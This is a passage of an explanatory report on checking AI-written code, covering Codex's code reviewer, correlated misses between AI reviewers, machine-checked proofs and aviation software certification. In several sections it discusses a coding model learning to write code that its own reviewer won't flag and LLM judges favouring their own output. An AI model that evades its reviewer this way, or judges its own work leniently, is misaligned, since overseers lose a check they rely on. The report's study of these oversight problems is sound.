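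OpenAI already used automatic graders to check a model's code during training. It wants these graders to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they sometimes reject good work, and they can use extra information about the task. A reviewer in daily use has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete description, and developers start ignoring it if it raises too many objections. Trębacz and colleagues therefore trained Codex to review code as a separate task instead of releasing the grader. They also feared that a model trained against a single checker would pick up habits, such as excessive caution, that would make its reviews worse.

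Earlier AI reviewers mostly saw the changed lines and perhaps a little code around them. Reviewing this way is fast, but it hides how a change affects the rest of the program. In the invoice fix, the changed lines show that a condition was removed from the query, but not whether another part of the program filters the results by customer. A reviewer with the whole repository can look for such a filter, and one that can run code can create two customers and check whose invoices the query returns.

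OpenAI tested its models' code reviews on recent changes to popular open-source projects and had people judge the comments. GPT-5, given only the changed lines and a default prompt, found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the repository and run code. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

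The judges in such tests can be wrong too, and a hurried judge may count a correct comment as a false alarm. OpenAI hired experienced engineers, but Trębacz said they still found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that Codex was right.

### Precision before recall

A reviewer's precision is the share of its comments that are correct, and its recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Asking for every possible issue raises recall and lowers precision. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall because developers bypass a noisy tool, and a bypassed tool finds nothing. It wants a comment to appear only when its expected benefit is positive:

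P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to check a comment, a false alarm wastes another 30, and a correct comment saves two hours. The reviewer should post a comment if it has at least a 30% chance of being correct. If the fault would expose customers' invoices and take 200 hours to clean up, the threshold falls below 0.4%. A single high threshold is therefore wrong for a product that handles both spelling mistakes and private data. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between catching faults and avoiding false alarms in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents that is stored with the code.

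The formula also assumes that a person checks each comment. If an agent does it, checking takes less human time and there is less reason to withhold comments, though Anthropic's night of more than 50 review rounds shows that agents can waste effort too.

OpenAI's figures from daily use mostly concern precision. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Both figures cover only comments the reviewer made, so neither measures what it missed. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix, which would be better evidence, but they give no number for it.

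### Codex on its own code

Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its cloud version. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but warn that the two groups may differ.

The seven-point gap could have several causes. Codex may raise weaker objections to its own code, or people who delegated a whole change to an agent may care less about fixing it. Neither percentage reflects the faults the reviewer missed, so a reviewer that overlooked half of Codex's bugs and commented sensibly on the rest would get a similar result.

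A second test comes closer to measuring how many faults the reviewer misses. OpenAI collected faults in its own code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It then varied how much computing the new reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could use. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious faults even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. But it consistently found more of the known faults in human-written code than in model-written code, and its results on model-written code fell faster as its computing was reduced.

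Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because the faults in Codex's code are subtler, in which case another company's reviewer would have trouble with them too. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would need to give that reviewer the same two sets of faults. If it did equally well on both, the shared model would be the more likely explanation.

The test also leaves out the most interesting faults, those that successive versions of Codex all overlook, because it includes only faults that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found. The measured recall is therefore probably too high, and perhaps more so for Codex's own code. The results describe models from late 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

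### Power to block a merge

In July 2026 the reviewer still had no formal authority over customers' code. Srikanth (2026) calls it "an additional reviewer" in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* and leaves hard enforcement to tests, branch protections and required approvals.

OpenAI's internal practice is less certain. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a September summary of an article in The New Stack, reports that an AI security review checks every engineer's pull request at OpenAI and can block the merge without human intervention. According to the summary, Thibault Sottiaux, who helped write the post on the reviewer, argues that people should now spend their effort on planning changes before anyone writes them.

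In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that Codex checks code changes, identifies vulnerabilities and helps developers fix them before deployment. He does not mention a power to block merges. The claim that Codex can do so rests on Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), which covered his post on 18 August. It is plausible, since a repository administrator can make any automatic check compulsory, but an outsider still can't tell which findings stop a merge or who may overrule them.

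OpenAI tells its customers to start more cautiously. *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, published by OpenAI, describes how customers can request a Codex security review with a comment, or have one run when a pull request opens or after every push. Running it after every push keeps the result tied to the latest revision. For companies that run the review in their own test systems, OpenAI recommends publishing advisory comments first and adjusting the instructions after looking at the results.

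Letting a reviewer block changes is also safer than letting it approve them. If a reviewer that can only block misses a fault, the change still needs whatever approval it needed before. If the company drops that approval because the AI review found nothing, any faults the AI missed go to users with no further check. Adding a second reviewer then helps only if it catches faults the first one misses.

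### The chance that two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose two reviewers examine the same set of faults. Give each reviewer a score of 1 for a fault it misses and 0 for a fault it finds. The first reviewer's average score is its miss rate, p1, and the variance of its scores is p1(1−p1). The same holds for the second reviewer with p2. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus p1p2, which is what that chance would be if the misses were independent. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Rearranged, this gives:

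P(both miss) = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table applies this formula to 1,000 faults, of which the first reviewer misses 200.

| Second reviewer | Its miss rate | ρ | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent misses | 20% | 0 | 40 |
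| Equally good, overlapping misses | 20% | 0.5 | 120 |
| Equally good, identical misses | 20% | 1 | 200 |
| Better, overlapping misses | 10% | 0.5 | 80 |
| Weaker, nearly independent misses | 30% | 0.1 | 78 |

If both reviewers miss the same faults, the second review catches nothing new. The last two rows show that a company shouldn't choose a second reviewer by its test score alone, because one that misses three times as many faults as its rival can be just as useful if it misses different faults from the first reviewer.

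When two reviewers' miss rates differ, ρ can't reach 1, because they can't share more misses than the better one makes. With rates of 20% and 10%, the highest possible value is about 0.67. For three or more reviewers, knowing the correlation between each pair isn't enough to work out how many faults get past them all.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even when the reviewers have nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee showed this mathematically in 1985 for programs written by separate teams, and the argument also applies to reviewers. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing an easy fault and a 35% chance of missing a hard one. Each reviewer then misses 20% of faults overall. If their misses were uncorrelated, both would miss 40 faults in 1,000. Even if they review each fault independently, both will miss about 62, because they tend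 to miss the same hard ones. This is a correlation (ρ) of 0.14, without any shared training.

### Evidence from students and from language models

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The calculations behind this idea relied on the programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a classic experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile-defence system, all from one specification. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

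Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were hard, and even though the students had not copied one another's mistakes, different errors in reasoning could lead to failure on the same inputs. The experiment shows that separate authors don't guarantee separate errors, but it didn't test reviewers, and the voting scheme could still have improved reliability.

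Language models have more in common than those students did because they learn from much of the same text. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were related systematically enough to group the models by them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, is a much larger study, comparing 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 on a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

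Models from different vendors can make nearly the same errors. A model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they agreed even more often across all questions. Their ρ in the formula was close to 1 on that test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that the overlap grew as models became more capable. If this holds for code, more capable reviewers will miss fewer faults, but a second reviewer will catch a smaller share of the faults the first one missed.

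*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) more recently tested how shared errors affect voting, using 15 models and a set of legal questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

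Every model was wrong on the remaining 1.6% of questions. Even if each model had answered half of the questions wrongly, 15 models with independent errors would all have failed on only about 0.003%. Some of the questions in the 1.6% may have had a faulty answer key, but the rest are hard to explain without a shared cause.

All of these studies of language models use tests with a fixed answer or rating, so they don't provide a value of ρ for code review. Agreement on the same wrong answer is also a different quantity from ρ. If two reviewers both pass the invoice query, they have both missed the fault, whatever their reasons, and the formula uses only how often that happens.

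Code also has an advantage over law exams because an agent can test a reviewer's claim by running the code. Voters on a legal question have no such test, so they can't easily recognise the one model that is right. If one reviewer in 15 reports that the invoice query returns a stranger's invoices, an agent can check by writing a test with two customers. A gate that investigates every serious finding could therefore come closer to the 98.4% than to the 84.3%. A gate that discards findings without majority support, as Anthropic's voting reviewers may do, loses part of this advantage.

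### Blind spots, self-preference and gaming

A reviewer can miss a fault in code written by its own model, which is a shared blind spot. It can also notice the fault but judge it too leniently, which is self-preference. These problems need different remedies, and either could produce a low rate of blocked merges.

The best-known evidence of self-preference comes from news summaries, not code. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to recognise and rate their own summaries among others. GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries at better than chance rates, and tended to score them higher even where people saw no difference in quality. Training that made a model better at recognising its own work also strengthened the preference. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges also gave higher scores to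 other models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

Removing the author's name won't fix a blind spot, and it may not eliminate self-preference either, because a model may recognise its own style. A company could tell the two problems apart by planting the same fault, such as a missing condition, in code by several authors, then asking the reviewer to list the faults and, separately, decide whether to merge the change. The reviewer has a self-preference if it lists the planted fault but approves the change more readily when its own model wrote it, and a blind spot if it never lists the fault.

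OpenAI also worries about a third mechanism, in which Codex could learn to write code that its reviewer won't flag. Trębacz said this could happen by default because both are parts of the same model. It would be worse than a fixed blind spot, since faults would gradually accumulate wherever the reviewer doesn't check.

The company watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues on Codex's code and on human code. This comparison is reasonable but hard to interpret, because the number of useful comments on Codex's code would fall if Codex learned either to evade review or to write better code. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that no clean direct measurement exists.

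### Another vendor's model

The leaderboard results give some support for buying the second review from another company, because models from the same provider share more errors. But the results also suggest that the benefit is smaller when both models are very accurate, and the Google and Writer pair shows that there can be no benefit at all.

The customer pays for a second service, has to let another company read its code, and may have to accept a weaker reviewer. In the table, a weaker reviewer with a ρ of 0.1 was about as good as a strong one with a ρ of 0.5. If the weaker reviewer's ρ were 0.3, both reviewers would miss 115 faults and the switch would make things worse. A company can't know which case it is in without measuring ρ on its own code.

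### A fresh context

A reviewer that starts without the author's conversation is much cheaper, and most of the gates described above already use one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a reason to expect some benefit. Tsui placed identical errors in models' own answers and in text that appeared to come from a user. The 14 models tested often corrected the error in the user's text but not in their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. So a model may miss an error while continuing its own work, even if it could recognise the same error elsewhere.

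The tests mostly used simple reasoning tasks and models that did not reason at length before answering, so the effect may be larger or smaller for coding agents. A fresh context also can't add knowledge the model lacks. If Codex hasn't learned that a certain library returns everything when given an empty list, starting a second conversation won't fix that.

A reviewer that doesn't see the author's conversation has to read the code again and misses anything useful in that conversation. A gate can limit that loss by showing the reviewer the author's explanation after the reviewer has recorded its own findings.

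### Different evidence

Two reviewers that share a model can still miss different errors if they look at different information. This is partly why repository access and code execution help OpenAI's reviewer. Custom rules go further by giving the reviewer knowledge that the code doesn't contain. Srikanth gives the example of an internal notification that looks experimental, so an agent might reasonably rename it. The change would compile, but another OpenAI service already listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. AGENTS.md contains a rule that the reviewer should protect this notification.

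OpenAI tested such rules on a set of known violations and harmless changes. The reviewer found 98% of the violations with the rules, compared with 58.3% without them. This is a large improvement from a few lines of text, but it covers only faults that somebody had foreseen and written a rule for. OpenAI also found that broad rules easily create noise, so a team has to keep its rules narrow and current.

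The same file can guide the agent that writes the code. This helps the agent avoid the fault, but it also gives author and reviewer a common source of error. If AGENTS.md contained the false claim that another layer of the bookkeeping program filters invoices by customer, both would probably rely on it, just as an engineer at Amazon relied on an outdated wiki. A test with two customers would check the filtering without depending on that claim. Machine-checked proofs are the most independent kind of check, since the program that checks them doesn't rely on a language model's judgment at all.

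Gathering this kind of evidence takes computing time, and someone has to maintain the tests and rules. It also requires a secure environment, because the reviewer runs code that nobody has approved yet. Neither OpenAI's rule test nor its comparison of reviewers measured how much the additional evidence reduced two reviewers' tendency to miss the same errors.

### Human checks

People and models make different mistakes, at least some of the time. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reconstructed pull requests that had passed human review and then contributed to incidents. It ran Codex on them as if the tool were part of the original review. Engineers responsible for those incidents then judged whether Codex's comments would have helped. OpenAI, which published the result as a customer story, reports that the comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, or roughly 22%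 of those examined.

The same figure means that Codex would not have helped in about 78% of the cases. This apparently heavy overlap between human and AI misses isn't enough to calculate ρ, which also depends on how often Codex finds faults that human reviewers caught. Its misses would be independent of theirs if it found only 22% of those faults as well, but strongly correlated if it found 90%. Some incidents may also have depended on traffic or settings that no reviewer could have seen in the code. And engineers who know how an incident ended may overestimate what a comment would have achieved.

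Adding a person can also make an AI reviewer's comments more reliable. OpenAI's earlier critic model, CriticGPT, sometimes invented bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that people working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone, while finding about as many real ones.

Human checks cost the most, and they can easily lose their independence. OpenAI has seen developers treat a thumbs-up from Codex as a sign that code is safe to deploy. If a person approves code because the AI found nothing, the person misses whatever the AI missed, and ρ approaches 1 even though one reviewer is human. A company could keep the human review independent by hiding the AI's verdict until the person has recorded a decision. This would be slow, so it makes sense mainly for changes whose failure would do serious harm, such as those that affect who can read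 customers' data.

### Measuring ρ before relying on it

A company can estimate the overlap for its own code by planting faults and giving both reviewers the same changes. Suppose it plants 200 faults and each reviewer misses 40, including 26 that both miss. The joint miss rate is 13%, and the formula gives a ρ of about 0.56. The company should repeat the test whenever either model changes. It should also use some faults from real incidents, because people who invent faults tend to think of familiar ones.

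Counting how many natural faults two reviewers both report, without planting any, underestimates the faults that remain if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. It assumes that the two catches are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, two reviewers each find 800, and ρ is 0.5. They find 720 faults in common and 880 in total. The formula estimates the total at 800 × 800 / 720, or about 889, so the company would believe that about 9 faults were left when there were 120.

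## Machine-checked proofs: certificates that anyone can verify

Planting faults lets a company estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, while a mathematical proof can show that a program has no errors of a particular kind. In the 1990s, Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* showed how such a proof could serve as a certificate. The paper dealt with the kernel, the core of an operating system, which sometimes has to run small programs, such as network traffic filters, written by strangers.

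In a method Necula and Lee called proof-carrying code, the kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what a program must do to count as safe. The program's author proves that the program obeys the policy and attaches the proof. The kernel then uses a small checker to test the proof against the code, and runs the program only if the proof holds.

Finding a proof can take great skill or a lot of computing, but checking one is mechanical, so the recipient doesn't need to know or trust whoever wrote it. A signed attestation, such as SLSA's, is only as trustworthy as its issuer, whereas anyone can issue a proof, including the coding agent that wrote the program. An attacker who alters the program will normally break the proof, and if the altered version still passes the check, it also obeys the policy. The remaining authority lies with whoever writes the policy, because the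 policy determines what the certificate means.

### The largest number in a list

Suppose an agent writes a function that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification is short:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall x :: x in a ==> x <= m
```

The `requires` line limits the promise to lists with at least one number. The first `ensures` line specifies that the result, m, is in the list, and the second specifies that no number in the list is larger than m.

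The function can start with the first number and go through the rest, keeping the largest so far as m. Its proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that m is one of the numbers checked so far and none of them is larger. This holds after the first number. If the next number is no larger than m, m stays the same and the invariant still holds. If it is larger, it becomes the new m, and it exceeds every earlier number because none of those exceeded the old m. By the end, the function has checked the whole list, so the invariant shows that the result meets the specification for every list, whereas a test shows this for only one.

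If the last line of the specification is missing, a function that always returns the first number satisfies the rest, and the checker will accept its proof. If only `m in a` is missing, a function can return the largest number plus a million and still pass.

The specification for the invoice query has the same weakness. If it requires only that the result contain every invoice of the logged-in customer, a query that returns everybody's invoices satisfies it. The specification must also require that the result contain nothing else.

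### How well models write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked them to write code and a proof that the code met them. A model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
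| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus (which checks Rust programs) leave much of the proof to an automatic solver. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must handle machine details such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them. In Lean, the author has to spell out more of the argument, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' training in Lean was mainly on mathematics.

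Some of the successes meant little because the specifications were flawed. The researchers manually inspected a sample of the specifications that the models had met and found that about 9% were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

Results from 2026 vary widely. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that verified 92.7% of the programs in an older Dafny benchmark but only 28.0% of the hard problems in a newer one. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) let a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 choose its own approach to proving lemmas (intermediate theorems) about software. It proved them all, including all 318 from a library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

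*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that on VeriContest, a set of 946 Rust problems published in May, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 92% of the time but could prove given code correct only 14% of the time. Models did even worse when they started from a plain description. According to *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), the best earlier end-to-end score on the benchmark's LeetCode problems was 5.51%. Opus 4.7 scored 1.88% with one attempt per problem. Since Kan and Kan got complete coverage from the same model, limited retries and the missing specification probably explain much of the low scores.

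Ordinary maintenance work usually has no specification. For *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, then had Claude Opus 4.8 resolve them under different conditions.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved, by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
| The issue, a verifier and an order to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
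| The issue and the places that needed changing | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three verifiers. A correct specification helped a lot, but one that the agent wrote for itself didn't help at all.

Ma and colleagues also had AI auditors look for inputs on which the first group's successful patches behaved differently from the human fix. This audit lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%, though some of the differences may be harmless, since a bug can have more than one correct fix. When the agent also had to verify its code against the correct specification, the success rate dropped by only 0.9 percentage points on average.

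### Proofs about software in use

The largest attempt so far at machine-checked proofs for widely used software comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 entry points, an average of about 750,000 lines each. People could not review that much text, but a reliable checker makes such a review unnecessary.

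The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on inputs under 64 MB. They do not show that an image decoder produces the right picture.

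РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, adds that a separate program, Rocq (formerly Coq), checked the proofs. The work exposed hundreds of hidden bugs, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code. The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't cover the compiled programs that run on them.

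Companies have also verified cryptographic code, where a small error can be disastrous. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has verified a cryptographic library but updates it cautiously because each audit takes so long. Inc. Russia also describes an AI tool that verified the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500. A comparable job had earlier taken three specialists five months.

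### What the recipient still has to trust

The checker is much smaller than the programs it certifies, but it can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The Lean team's account, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the false proof to a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. The team released a fix an hour after receiving a report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted.

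A second, independently written checker offers some protection. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The independent checker nanoda did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. In a later case that Lean describes, nanoda accepted the same false proof as the main kernel, so checkers, like reviewers, can miss the same fault. Another remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that an effort to do this had already uncovered one bug.

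Checking a large proof can also require more computing power than most recipients have. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, describes his attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

Proofs about source code also assume that the compiler and supporting software work correctly. A programmer who writes at kirancodes.me had a Claude agent attack a compression program whose Lean proof shows that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. In over 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. Anthropic and Theorem avoided having to trust a compiler by proving properties of the machine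 code, as Necula and Lee had done.

A proof also relies on assumptions about code that it does not cover. When a fix called an existing function, Ma and colleagues summarised that function as an axiom, a statement the proof takes for granted, and tested the axiom on many inputs. For the invoice query, an axiom might be that the login system always supplies the right customer number. If it doesn't, the proven query will return a stranger's invoices. Proofs about software also don't protect against faulty memory chips.

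### Who reviews the specification

If a model writes the code, the proof and the specification, the checker only confirms that the three agree. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors examine specifications that Claude had written from the issue alone, and only 56% passed. Most failures were omissions. Claude described the functions it covered fairly accurately but covered too few, so code could satisfy the specification without fixing the bug.

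A short specification is easier to review than code. A product manager at the bookkeeping company could read "exactly the logged-in customer's invoices" and ask whether that includes cancelled ones, a question that might not occur to anyone reading eleven lines of database code. But specifications aren't always short. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked the trickiest definitions carefully.

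Reviewers must also check that the formal statement matches the claim people will rely on. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of the mathematics papers it published in October. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

Testing a specification with wrong programs is more reliable than only reading it. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject the original faulty code and most versions with a small deliberate error, then had AI auditors try to write bad code that would pass. For the function above, a gate could submit a program that always returns the first number. For the invoice query, it should submit the version without the customer condition. As with tests, somebody other than the authoring agent should choose these wrong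 programs.

### Which software is worth proving

Bursuc and colleagues imagine verification as the last step of every compiler, with people writing only specifications. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the verification startup &Truth, told Metz in *Cyber Defence* that the methods behind AI's recent successes in mathematics can also verify software. Leo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon's cloud division, discusses a fully verified software stack with Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. The falling cost of proofs supports these views, though Barrett has a commercial interest in verification.

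Skeptics mostly accept that proofs are getting easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model of the system. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. The same report quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults by testing.

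A more basic objection is that most software has no specification worth proving. The requirements for an invoice page change with customers' wishes, and a complete description of the page could be as long as its code and just as likely to contain mistakes. Ma and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of this view. They tried their method on 266 larger tasks, and in only 22 did all three verifiers fail because the change had no effect that a specification could describe, such as renaming or moving code. However, they worked backwards from patches already known to be correct, and a company deciding whether to merge a new change has no such patch.

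The sceptics are probably right about complete specifications for everyday business software. Narrow properties are more promising, because people can write them once and apply them to many programs. One example is "no input crashes the program". Another is "no customer receives another customer's invoice", which could cover every query in the bookkeeping product. Proving these properties would not show whether the invoice page is any good.

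### Withdrawing a proof

A change to the code is the easiest case to handle, because a gate can rerun the proof on each new revision and issue a new certificate if it passes, without another human review. If the proof covers machine code, a compiler update also requires a new check, even when the source code hasn't changed.

When a fault is found in the checker, a company should stop relying on any result from the affected version. It can keep the proofs, because sound ones will pass again in the corrected checker. Rechecking them is possible only if the company has stored the full proofs, not just a record that they passed, and has enough computing power to check them all.

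False assumptions are harder to trace. If an update changes how the login system supplies customer numbers, the invoice query's hash stays the same and its proof still passes, but the guarantee no longer holds. A certificate should therefore list its assumptions and the version of any outside software they describe, so that a company can find every proof that depends on a false assumption.

Of the reasons to withdraw a certificate, a wrong specification is the most dangerous, because rerunning the proof will never reveal it. Someone has to notice that the specification was inadequate, perhaps after a customer has seen someone else's invoices. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the recipient writes the policy and can tighten it, and programs that can't meet the new policy then fail the check. A company that receives the specification along with AI-written code doesn't have this control unless it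 takes over the specification. The company needs to name an owner for the specification who can withdraw the certificate and warn everyone relying on it, because nobody has a duty to revoke a proof when anyone can issue one.

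## Aviation: delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, unlike with proofs, regulators have a legal duty to withdraw an unsound approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify an aircraft design, including its software, before airlines may carry passengers in it. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, several official inquiries examined how well this delegation had worked.

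### Software levels and independence

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards body, published in 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts it as a way to meet the certification rules, provided that the developer satisfies every objective for the software's level. The level depends on the worst harm a failure could cause, which engineers work out in a safety assessment of the whole system. Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, counts the objectives as follows:

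| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

Some other guides count three fewer independent objectives at levels A to D.

A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Running a program for that long would take about 114,000 years, so DO-178C instead controls how people write and verify the software. Suppose a program warns pilots when fuel runs low, and the safety assessment puts it at level B. The developers break down the system's requirements into ones detailed enough to program from, then write code in which every part traces back to a requirement. Reviewers check the requirements and the code against each other. Tests must cover every requirement and exercise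 every decision in the code.

As with a proof, software that meets all 69 objectives can still endanger the aircraft if the requirements are wrong.

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. For verification, this means someone other than the item's developer checks it, or a tool does an equivalent check. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another tool supplier, explains that the aim is to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. For example, the programmer who wrote the fuel warning should not also write the tests of its detailed requirements. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to make sure faults get corrected.

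This condition is weaker than IEEE's full independence because the verifier can work for the same company and report to the same manager as the developer. A colleague who reviews a pull request might well satisfy it. Airborne software differs because DO-178C specifies what the colleague has to check and requires a record of the result.

### When a tool needs its own approval

Developers often use other programs to generate or check code. If a tool replaces or reduces a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output, they must qualify the tool, or show that it is reliable enough for that use. The rules are in a companion standard, DO-330. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that the test is whether the organisation relies on a tool's output without full manual verification.

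Take a generator that turns diagrams of a control system into code. If engineers verify the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, the generator needs no qualification. If they want to skip that work, they have to qualify the generator, to a standard that depends on how much harm it could do. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For level A software they apply like this:

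| What the tool does, with nobody verifying its output | AI equivalent | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Produces code for the aircraft, so it could insert an error | A coding agent | TQL-1 |
| Checks code, and its result also justifies skipping some other step | An AI reviewer whose approval lets the team drop some tests | TQL-4 |
| Checks code and could miss an error | An AI reviewer that replaces one human review | TQL-5 |

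TQL-1 requires the tool's developers to work almost as rigorously as those of level A software, with written requirements, traceable code and thorough tests. TQL-5 mostly requires evidence that the tool does what its users need.

### AI models that write airborne code

EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI-based tools in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

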